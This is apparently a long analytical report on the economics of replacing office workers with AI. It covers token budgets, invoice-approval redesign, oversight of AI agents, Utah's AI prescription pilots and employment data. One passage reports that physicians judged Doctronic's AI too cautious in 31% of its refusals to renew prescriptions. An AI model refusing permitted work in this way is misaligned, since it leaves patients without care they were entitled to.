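A company's AI bill per employee can rise even as AI gets cheaper for every task, because staff may use it more. It can even make sense for a company to keep a worker and spend more on AI than on that worker's salary. InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026) cites data from Jellyfish, a company that tracks software teams, suggesting that the developers who use AI most are twice as productive as others but use ten times the resources. Suppose a developer costs $16,000 a month and normally uses $1,800 of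 AI. To double its output, the company can either hire a second developer or let the first one use ten times as much AI. Hiring would add $17,800 a month, including the second developer's AI, while the heavier AI use would add only $16,200, even though the total AI bill of $18,000 would exceed the developer's pay.

| Option | Pay | AI | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers with normal AI use | $32,000 | $3,600 | $35,600 |
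| One developer with heavy AI use | $16,000 | $18,000 | $34,000 |

The second option is $1,600 cheaper, even though the AI costs more than the developer. The company still needs the developer to decide what to build and to direct the agents. If normal use cost more than $2,000 a month, hiring a second developer would be cheaper.

In this example, AI replaces a developer the company would otherwise have hired, so comparing the AI bill with the remaining developer's pay is misleading. The Jellyfish figures are only a rough guide to real returns, because the best developers may also use AI the most. InternetUA also mentions a survey by another company, Faros AI, in which coding errors increased along with programmers' productivity.

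A project can also look expensive when measured by its AI bill per employee, even if AI lowered the total cost of the work. Suppose one engineer, with some help from colleagues, uses AI agents to rewrite a large program in three and a half months, and the AI bill is $120,000. Without AI, the rewrite would have taken five engineers a year or two.

That bill comes to about $34,000 a month, more than twice a typical engineer's pay. But doing the work by hand would have cost $960,000 if the five engineers took one year, or $1.92 million if they took two, at $16,000 a month each. The total AI bill is 6% to 13% of that cost.

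The full saving is smaller because people also worked on the AI version. The engineer's pay for three and a half months would add $56,000. If four colleagues each spent half their time on the project, their pay would add another $112,000. The total would be $288,000, or 30% of the cost of five engineers for a year. The company might also never have paid a team to do the rewrite by hand, in which case it would gain a new program but wouldn't save $960,000.

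The same correction applies to smaller projects. In *Our AI agent experience*, an opinion piece written with the executive Joe Mohen, Cohen (2026) describes a company that was quoted $60,000 for a new website. Three employees with no experience of building websites made one in three days, using a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens. If the tokens cost $300, the quote was 200 times the AI bill. But the employees' nine days of combined work, at our worker's $60 an hour, cost another $4,320, so the quote was about 13 times the total cost. The saving is still large, though the two executives chose the example to argue against limiting AI use.

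### How companies changed their AI budgets

By the summer of 2026, other companies were also limiting their spending. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Meta and AT&T had capped employees' AI use and that Amazon had dropped a leaderboard ranking staff by how much AI they used. In August, *Uber’s tech chief says the AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that companies were starting to demand a return on their token spending.

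Budgets are hard to set partly because the cost of a task is unpredictable. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026) describes research in which the same agent's costs on the same task varied by up to 30 times. An average of $3 could include some attempts that cost 50 cents and others that cost $15. A company that runs thousands of similar tasks can plan around the average, but a manager with a small budget could spend much of it on a few expensive attempts.

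Some businesses told Ramp that they had made cheaper models the default across the whole company because standard models performed well enough. The most advanced models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September. The average price that Ramp's customers paid for OpenAI and Anthropic models dropped from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 56 cents in late October. Companies responded to the lower prices mainly by using AI more. In the week ending 23 October, they used 37% more tokens than in the same week of the previous month but spent only 9% more.

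The consulting firm Accenture took a stricter approach. *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude Per Month* (Cox, 2026) reported in October that some employees who had been spending as much as $1,000 a month were looking for ways to keep their access. Cohen adds that Accenture pays the first $29 centrally and that employees must charge anything above it to a project. Accenture denies putting a firm limit on access. In July it had advised other companies to avoid blanket cuts, noting that fewer than 10% of users and workflows usually account for most of the bill.

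Twenty-nine dollars pays for nine of our $3 attempts. A tenth would free about an hour of the worker's time, worth $61 after subtracting the agent's cost, but the worker would need a project to charge the attempt to. A strict cap would therefore block some tasks on which AI costs 2.5% as much as a person.

Such a cap can still make sense to a finance department. The $3 shows up in the accounts immediately, while the salary stays the same and the freed hour may produce nothing. Charging the cost to a project makes someone decide whether the work is worth it. More than 65% of Accenture's bookings are for fixed-price contracts, so extra token costs reduce its own profit. Staff time that AI saves on those contracts benefits Accenture only if it can move those people to other paid work.

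These limits have slowed the growth of AI spending without reversing it. Total AI spending by Ramp's customers reached a new peak in October, but was only 1.65% higher than in September.

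## Field and historical studies of why work processes slow replacement

Companies in Ramp's data keep buying more AI, mostly for employees to use, even where an agent costs a few percent of what a person costs for the same task. This may partly be because companies need some people for more than the work they do. For example, an accounts clerk who checks an invoice also gives the company a name for its audit trail, which it would still need if an agent did the checking.

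Someone in this position can be called a human proxy, a person whose place in a process stands in for something else the organisation needs, such as identity, authority or liability. There is no established measure of how much delay they cause, but they are easy to find in ordinary office work.

### What people supply besides the work

A payroll clerk who changes an employee's bank details logs in with a password and a phone code, and the payroll system records who made the change. An AI agent could use the clerk's account, but the system would then record the agent's changes under the clerk's name, and nobody could tell which of them had redirected a salary. Before the agent takes over, the company has to give it its own account, restrict what that account can change, log its actions and decide who can switch it off.

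An accountant who signs a client's tax return accepts liability for it. If the return is wrong, the client can sue the firm and a professional body can discipline the accountant, but neither can sue or discipline an AI model. Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group told Fortune (2026) that "some human person has to be responsible for that process". A firm that wants agents to prepare returns without a full review therefore has to find someone willing to sign returns they haven't read closely, and an insurer willing to cover that person.

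A marketing manager who can approve purchases of up to $5,000 may know less about a software licence than the assistant who asked for it, but only the manager has the authority to commit the company's money. If an AI agent researches the purchase and the manager always accepts its recommendation, the agent in effect makes the decision, although the manager keeps the formal authority. To transfer that authority, the company has to set out how much the agent may spend, which suppliers it may use, and when it must ask a person.

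The company also has to keep duties separate, so that nobody both makes a transaction and checks it. The British bank Barings collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore hid enormous losses while also controlling the settlement of his own trades. An agent that adds suppliers, approves their invoices and pays them would recreate that weakness. Spinellis's *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* compares handing work to an agent with delegating it to people, which suggests that companies can adapt controls they already have.

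Office workers share information in meetings that nobody writes down. At a weekly operations meeting, a buyer might mention that a supplier delivered damaged parts, so the accounts clerk knows to hold the supplier's next invoice. If an AI agent replaces the clerk, someone has to record every such dispute where the agent will find it. Transcripts would help, but only with what people say in the meeting.

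Companies often set a department's budget by its headcount. Suppose a customer support department receives $117,000 for each position. If the manager replaces one position with an AI agent, the finance department takes back the $117,000, and the support department may still have to pay for the agent. The company saves money, but the manager has a smaller budget. Funding the department by the number of requests it resolves would give the manager a reason to use the agent, but the company would first have to agree on what counts as resolved.

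### Invoice approval before and after a redesign

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent in the finance department of an imaginary mid-sized firm. The agent reads invoices, matches them to purchase orders, summarises any discrepancies and sends the result to the right budget holder. It can schedule a routine invoice for payment, but a manager still has to release the money.

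The following example uses illustrative numbers for a similar process. A company handles 2,000 invoices a month, and staff time costs $1 a minute, as it does for our $60-an-hour worker. Each dollar of staff cost in the table therefore represents a minute of staff time.

| Step | Staff cost without AI | Time taken | Staff cost with an agent added | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the invoice | $6 | 1 day | $1 | Same day |
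| Match it to the order | $5 | 1 day | $2 | Same day |
| Budget holder approves | $3 | 3 days | $3 | 3 days |
| Finance manager approves | $2 | 2 days | $2 | 2 days |
| Release the payment | $1 | 1 day | $1 | 1 day |
| Total | $17 | 8 days | $9 | 6 days |

The agent costs 30 cents per invoice, which brings the total to $9.30. Staff now spend three minutes entering and matching each invoice instead of 11. But each invoice still takes six days to pay, because it spends most of that time waiting for approvals.

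The company then redesigns the process. Budget holders already approve each purchase when they place the order, so asking them again when the invoice arrives adds little. Under the new rules, the agent pays an invoice without further approval if it is for less than $5,000, matches an approved order and a delivery record, and comes from a supplier whose bank details haven't changed. Suppose that 80% of invoices qualify, and that an employee checks one in 20 of these after payment, spending ten minutes on each. The remaining invoices are harder to process and take 15 minutes of staff time each.

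| Route | Share of invoices | Staff cost | Agent cost | Total | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays automatically | 80% | $0.50 | $0.30 | $0.80 | 1 day |
| People handle it | 20% | $15.00 | $0.30 | $15.30 | 6 days |
| Average | | $3.40 | $0.30 | $3.70 | 2 days |

Over a year, adding the agent to the old steps saves $184,800, and the redesign saves another $134,400. If the redesign costs $150,000, the company recovers that in a little over 13 months. In both versions, the agent does $11 worth of entering and matching for 30 cents, a cost ratio of 2.7%, so the second saving comes from changing the approvals.

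To make that change, the company needs reliable delivery records, a supplier list that nobody can alter unnoticed, and auditors who accept sample checks. Teams that buy first and tell finance later have to start placing orders properly. The company also risks more wrong payments. The redesign saves $7 for each invoice the agent pays automatically, so if a wrong payment costs $2,000 on average, the saving disappears once the agent makes one more wrong payment per 286 invoices than people would have.

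Much of this redesign doesn't require a language model. Companies have long had software that matches invoices to orders and deliveries. AI can read messier invoices, so more of them qualify for automatic payment. But a company that kept its double approvals when ordinary software made them unnecessary may well keep them when it adds an AI agent.

### Electric motors in old factories

The economic historian Paul David made a similar argument about electricity in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Electric motors were driving factory machinery by the early 1880s, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, but in 1900 they still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

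A steam-powered factory typically ran on one huge engine, which turned its machines through shafts and belts. As History News Network explains, this meant building the factory on many floors around the engine, with all the belts running at the same speed. Many owners who bought electric motors attached them to the existing shafts and kept the same building and order of work, so they gained little.

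Factories gained more when they gave each machine its own motor, a change that *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces from 1880 to 1930. Devine found that this saved energy and, more importantly, let factories produce more with the same labour and capital. Without shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines in the order the work required, and workers could stop one machine for repairs without stopping the rest. But redesigning a factory this way usually required a new building, and scrapping a steam plant that still worked made no sense. The best electric factories therefore appeared first in industries that were already expanding, such as tobacco and transport equipment.

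In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) find that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly only after the First World War, more than 30 years after the first electric motors in factories. They link the acceleration to a new kind of factory built around electricity.

Prices mattered too. Electricity became cheaper and more reliable in these years, while wages rose as immigration fell, so replacing labour became more attractive around the time owners were learning to build better factories. The history of electrification is therefore evidence that a useful machine can spend decades in workplaces designed for something else, but it doesn't show that relative cost is irrelevant.

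### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson turned this pattern into a general theory in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose five of a company's 100 employees spend a year redesigning its processes. Output falls by 5% while the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The new processes are a valuable asset, but the usual statistics count most of the redesign as an expense instead of an investment. If the same 100 people later produce 10% more, measured productivity rises by more than it should, because the statistics leave out the asset behind the gain. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like the letter J.

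"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates that American productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures once hidden investments connected with computers and software were counted. The estimate covers the whole economy and relies partly on companies' market values, so it is a poor guide to how long one firm will wait for its gains.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the theory on individual firms in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, using US Census Bureau data on manufacturers. Adopting AI reduced productivity by about 1.3 percentage points at first, and the estimated loss was far larger after correcting for differences between adopters and non-adopters. Older firms lost the most, and almost a third of their loss came from a decline in structured management, such as tracking performance indicators. Early adopters later grew faster than other firms.

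The direction of these results is more reliable than their size, which varies greatly with the method. The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, when manufacturers were more likely to use AI to predict breakdowns than to write emails. A language model that a firm can rent and start using the same day may cause a smaller dip. Even so, managers whose bonuses depend on this year's results have a reason to put off a redesign that won't bring benefits for two years.

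### Where the comparison with electricity may fail

AI can use tools made for people. An agent can read a scanned invoice, search an inbox and click through an old accounting program, so the company in our example saved almost $185,000 a year without changing its approvals. A company can also change most of its rules more easily than its buildings.

AI can also help with the redesign, which electric motors could not do for factories. An agent could go through two years of invoices to find the approvals that never changed a decision, then draft new rules and write the software that connects the delivery records. If this cut the cost of the redesign from $150,000 to $50,000, the company would recover its money in four and a half months.

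Other differences between AI and electric motors suggest longer delays. A motor bought in 1900 was much the same machine five years later, but a company that designs its checks around one AI model's weaknesses may find that the next model has different ones. Large early savings can also make the redesign seem less urgent, just as owners who had put motors on their old shafts had less reason to rebuild. And auditors and insurers don't have to agree sooner just because the software is faster. Four decades is probably far too long a forecast for office work, but getting people to agree could easily take longer than the technical changes.

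### What happens when AI becomes an "employee"

Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 human resources and finance managers in North America and the European Union. About 31% said their companies present AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said AI agents appear on their organisation charts.

The researchers then tested whether this affects how carefully managers check AI's work. They gave each manager 20 minutes to review up to five documents that contained deliberate errors. Everyone got the same documents, but the researchers told some managers that an AI tool had drafted them, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and others that a human employee called Alex had. They collected 813 usable responses.

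Labelling the AI an employee rather than a tool made no significant difference across the whole sample. But among managers whose companies already had agents on their organisation charts, those who thought they were checking an AI employee's work were about 16% worse at detecting errors than those who thought it came from a tool. They were also more likely to ask someone else to check the documents again, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covers the version of the paper released in July. One manager told the researchers that when something goes wrong, colleagues ask why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake.

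The 16% figure is tentative. If the 23% share also held in the final sample, the subgroup had fewer than 190 managers, or about 60 for each label. Companies also chose for themselves whether to put agents on their charts, so those that did may differ from the rest in other ways, although Wiles and colleagues found that neither company size nor industry explained the pattern.

An effect of that size would be expensive. In the two-hour task, 30% of attempts fail, so a reviewer who missed 16% of the failures would let a mistake through in about one task in 21. At $1,000 per mistake, the average cost of a task would rise from $59 to $101, eliminating most of the saving compared with the worker's $120.

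Companies don't seem to get anything in return for presenting AI as an employee. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues say in their own summary of the experiment that it didn't meaningfully increase managers' intention to adopt AI. Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who is responsible for its mistakes. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* argues that naming an owner is the easy part. An owner who has no time to check the agent's work, or no power to overrule it, does little more than provide a name for the audit trail.

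### Queues for code review

Software companies have reached the limits of human review sooner than most other companies because AI writes so much of their code. A developer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the main program.

In 2025 Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, published data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91%. Faros benefits when companies worry about bottlenecks, and the teams weren't chosen at random. But Chen and Stratton also found a bottleneck in code review, which is independent evidence of the same problem.

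Delays can grow much faster than the amount of code. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where work arrives at random and reviews vary in length,

average time in review = 1 ÷ (review capacity − changes submitted)

Suppose a team can review 50 changes a week. If developers submit 40, each change spends an average of half a working day in review. If AI raises submissions by 20%, to 48, the average rises fivefold, to two and a half working days. Above 50 changes a week, the backlog grows until the team reviews faster or developers submit less.

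Cheaper AI makes this worse, because developers submit more. Companies can run more automated tests, have a second AI look for mistakes first, or let low-risk changes through without human review. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that a company must also work out how many agents one expert can oversee without tiring and making too many errors. At 20 minutes per review, our worker could check at most 24 of the agent's two-hour tasks in an eight-hour day, however little the agent cost.

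### Withdrawing approval in stages in Utah

A Utah pilot running from October 2026 to October 2027 shows how an organisation can remove human approval gradually. Nolla Health's app prescribes creams and gels to adults with milder acne, from $4.99 a month. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face, and the AI chooses from a short list of approved treatments. Utah's AI policy office can relax state rules for a limited time so companies can test such products, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

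The table gives the stages from ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). The costs are illustrative and based on a review taking five minutes of a physician's time at $150 an hour.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Review cost per prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve every prescription in advance | $25.00 |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | $12.50 |
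| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month | $1.25 |

In the third stage, a physician also reviews every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a person. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state.

On these assumptions, reviewing one prescription in the first stage costs about as much as a patient pays in five months. In the third stage, it would cost about a quarter of one month's payment. Evidence that physicians can safely stop reading every case makes the service affordable, even if the AI costs the same to run in both stages.

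Physicians remain responsible throughout. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that every prescription goes out under the licence of a named physician, and that Nolla must have malpractice cover for the AI or insure itself. After a serious adverse event, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours and return to full physician review. Although Utah is removing the need for a physician's approval, Nolla still needs physicians who will put their names to prescriptions they haven't read.

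An earlier Utah pilot suggests that these stages can take a long time. Since January, Doctronic's AI has offered to renew existing prescriptions for $4. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that after seven months, physicians were still reviewing every renewal before it went out. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, agreement rose to 97%. When the AI declined to renew a prescription, physicians considered it too cautious 31% of the time. Doctronic's own physicians made these judgements, so the figures warrant some doubt, but they don't suggest that the AI's ability was the main obstacle.

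*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes state data showing that Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, about a quarter, between January and September. Some of the other patients may have given up. Utah has also made the first stage longer. Doctronic could originally move to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 for each group of medicines.

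Authority was also a problem. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state kept the pilot going and set up a working group with the board. Utah also can't waive federal law, although the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

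Most office work has fewer rules than medicine, so a finance department could use the same stages for its invoices without asking a state government. At 2,000 invoices a month, it would have plenty of evidence within weeks. It would still need someone to decide that 95% agreement was good enough.

### Whether new firms can avoid the delay

A new company has no old work processes to replace. It can write its payment rules for AI agents from the first day, and it has no managers whose budgets depend on headcount. If new companies can charge less than established ones, AI could replace office workers through competition, as established companies lose customers before they finish reorganising.

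Some evidence supports this view. Electrification worked best where owners were building new factories, and the firms that lost most from early industrial AI were old. The trial that taught startups how others had reorganised around AI is also encouraging, but it compared startups only with each other, so it doesn't measure their advantage over established companies.

The more dramatic examples are weaker evidence. Krass describes HurumoAI, a company whose only human is its founder, the journalist Evan Ratliff. The company is partly a joke, and its one product is an app that procrastinates for the user. Synthpop, which automates patient intake for hospitals, is a more serious business, but one of its investors still expects people to oversee the AI.

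Founders can also be reluctant to let AI work alone. In an experiment that Buteau summarises, founders who thought AI was as good as people on about half of customer service enquiries still disagreed sharply about whether to let it handle such work unsupervised. Showing founders optimistic rather than pessimistic evidence raised their estimates of AI's performance by about five percentage points and their willingness to let it work alone by about four. They still differed widely after seeing the evidence, so replacement may not be quick even in firms without old procedures.

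New firms also have to deal with other people's processes. Nolla and Doctronic, two young companies built around AI, need physicians and the state to agree before their software can act alone. A startup whose agents send an invoice within seconds will still wait six days to be paid if two of the customer's managers must approve the invoice.

AI-based firms would also need time to win customers from established companies. If they had 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would take more than five and a half years to reach half of it. Established companies could copy them during those years, and could buy the same agents at the same price.

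## Employment data and the record of forecasts

If AI replaced office workers as soon as it cost less than they do, noticeable numbers of them should already be losing work. On many software tasks, an AI agent has cost about 3% as much as a person since 2025, and on the professional tasks in *GDPval* the running cost was lower still. Employment records can be used to test the prediction, but they show who has a job, not why, so the results depend heavily on which groups researchers compare.

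### Chatbots and jobs in Denmark

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 Danish occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accountants, office clerks and software developers. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare how these outcomes changed for chatbot users and similar non-users after ChatGPT came out. They used the same method to compare workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that didn't.

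Pay and hours hardly differed. The confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction, and there was no clear effect even among daily users. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost staff, including young staff, at about the same rates as other workplaces.

People's work did change, and 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. An hour a day would be worth about $15,000 a year at our worker's rate, but the time saved didn't show up as shorter hours or fewer jobs.

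Humlum and Vestergaard revised the paper in March 2026, but their employment records end in December 2024, when most office workers used AI to answer questions and draft text, not to have it carry out long tasks on its own. A 2% limit also allows for some replacement. Cutting one job at our company of forty people would reduce its headcount by 2.5%, which is just over that limit.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can also miss jobs lost because of AI. A firm that hasn't adopted AI may stop hiring because it expects to adopt it soon, or because it is losing customers to a rival that already has. Employment would then fall in both groups, and the comparison might show no difference between them.

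### Young workers in American payroll records

American payroll data are more recent and suggest a larger effect on one group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for other firms. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, a rating of how far language models could do or speed up each occupation's tasks.

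Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The main estimate compares the two:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs. The same calculation gave 15% with data up to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Because the younger group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, total employment in the most exposed jobs still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% across all occupations.

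The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs became less likely to leave or lose them after 2022, as did young workers elsewhere. Base pay changed little. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, and didn't appear where people mostly use it to help with their work.

The cost threshold does not explain the age pattern well. A $3 AI attempt at a two-hour task costs 5% as much as a junior employee who costs $30 an hour, but only 2.5% as much as our $60-an-hour worker. If relative cost decided who went first, experienced workers would be more at risk, as Banerjee and colleagues' model implies for front-line staff, but the payroll records show the opposite. The likelier explanation is that AI can do a larger share of junior employees' work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues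 found that young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, although this pattern was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for education.

Falling prices don't explain why the gap kept widening either. GPT-4o already cost only 7 cents per attempt on tasks worth hundreds of dollars, but its work was not good enough to save money.

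### Other explanations for the gap

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began falling at about the time rates rose, before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) replied that rates affect employment generally but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. In their August revision, allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at 18 percentage points. Their measure of sensitivity comes mainly from industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

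Education is a more serious problem, because the 18-point gap shrinks to 9 points when the researchers allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. The payroll data don't show which estimate is better. It is 9 if graduates' jobs suffered for a reason unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is replacing the knowledge that people learn at university, allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 is the better estimate.

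The pandemic also distorted the starting point. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points, and the first 13 only reversed that rise. The reversal doesn't explain the remaining 17 or so points, which came after November 2022.

It is also unclear how far the result applies outside ADP's customers. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, which include much office work, the two gaps were 23 and 21 points. The payroll result therefore looks fairly reliable for office jobs, although its cause is still uncertain.

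In Danish records, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, which makes the cause harder to identify. Either something else was hurting young workers, or AI was affecting hiring at firms that had barely adopted it. Remote work is one possible cause, since it makes new staff harder to train, but in the American payroll data the gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home.

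Unemployment figures show less sign of trouble. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined official US survey data for June to August 2026, when new graduates look for their first jobs. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was not clearly higher than in earlier summers, and had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but were not searching made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate showed no increase over time either.

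The payroll and unemployment results can both be right. If a graduate who would once have become a junior analyst manages a shop instead, unemployment doesn't rise, but the payroll data show one fewer young analyst.

### What companies report

Executives should know whether AI has led them to cut staff. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted by central banks and universities between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, more than 90% of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm in the previous three years.

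Government surveys show similar results. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports results from the US Census Bureau, which asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over six months. In the survey run from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. Two years earlier, the figures were 2.8%, 2.6% and 94.6%. *Generative AI* (Bank Underground, 2026) reports that 23% of firms in Britain used AI, and only 4% of those had reduced their headcount.

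These surveys could understate the change, because a manager may not attribute an unfilled vacancy to AI. They also count firms rather than workers, and most firms are small. Even so, thousands of executives would find it hard to overlook replacement on the scale that a 3% cost ratio might suggest.

Adoption has grown since those surveys. The share of US businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share had reached 40.7%, according to Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any part of the business, so earlier figures aren't comparable. Yotzov and colleagues found much higher use, at 78% of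 American firms, partly because they asked about a list of technologies that included robots.

National productivity figures are not yet much use for measuring AI's effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in US businesses outside farming had risen 2.1% over the year, a growth rate near the bottom of its range for the past two years. Executives in the four-country survey estimated that AI had raised their firms' productivity by 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1 percentage points a year. Ordinary fluctuations in national productivity growth would hide an effect that small.

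### Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its new AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in a month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna's workforce fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later.

The two numbers mostly concern different people, so the second doesn't prove the first. Outside contractors employed most of Klarna's service agents, so replacing them would barely have changed Klarna's headcount. The company's own staff shrank largely because it stopped most hiring and didn't replace people who left.

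In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting human agents again. Klarna still kept its AI assistant, and its own staff had fallen below 3,000 by late 2025, so the change was not the full reversal that many people took it for.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff union said that calls were rising and that team leaders were having to answer phones. In August the bank cancelled the cuts and admitted that the jobs weren't redundant. It had misjudged how much work was left for people, and a cheaper bot wouldn't have corrected that mistake. The bank employs tens of thousands of people, so neither the cuts nor the reversal would have been noticeable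 in its total headcount.

Companies can also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, argues that until December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do any of the jobs firms were cutting. He invests in AI companies and has an interest in playing down job losses, but the timing of many earlier announcements supports his argument.

### Replacement without layoffs

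Suppose four of the forty people at our company leave in a typical year, and after the redesign around the agent it needs only thirty-nine. It hires three people instead of four. Headcount falls by 2.5% and nobody loses a job, but hiring falls by 25%. The person most affected is whoever would have got the fourth job, and layoff counts don't include them. Hiring data should therefore show replacement sooner than total employment does, particularly for people looking for their first job.

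To estimate how many jobs are missing in this way, researchers must assume how many there would otherwise have been. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report one such estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and a group called RAISE US. If white-collar employment in the United States had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would be about 33.4 million such jobs by their definition. There are about 31.9 million, which is 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

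That decline began more than two years before any model in METR's tests could complete two-hour software tasks half the time, so AI is unlikely to explain the early part of it. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Their other finding, which relates more directly to AI, is that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level roles was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. In the wider economy, that share hardly changed.

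Employment records also don't show when a company uses AI for work it used to buy from outside. Ramp's payment data suggest that some firms have replaced freelancers with AI, which leaves their payrolls unchanged. Payroll can also stay the same when an employee gives AI a task that would have gone to a colleague. In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said AI now did work that they had once handed to a coworker or contractor. The survey didn't track what happened to the people who used to do that work.

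Growth can hide replacement completely. If our company uses the time AI saves to take on more business with the same forty people, the employment figures don't change. We can only guess how many more people it would have hired without AI, because it might have charged more and never won the extra business.

### Forecasts of ability and forecasts of jobs

A forecast of when AI will replace office workers has to combine estimates of what AI will be able to do, what it will cost and how quickly companies will use it. Most of the prominent forecasts concentrate on AI's abilities.

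The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The update's authors all now think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one AI company.

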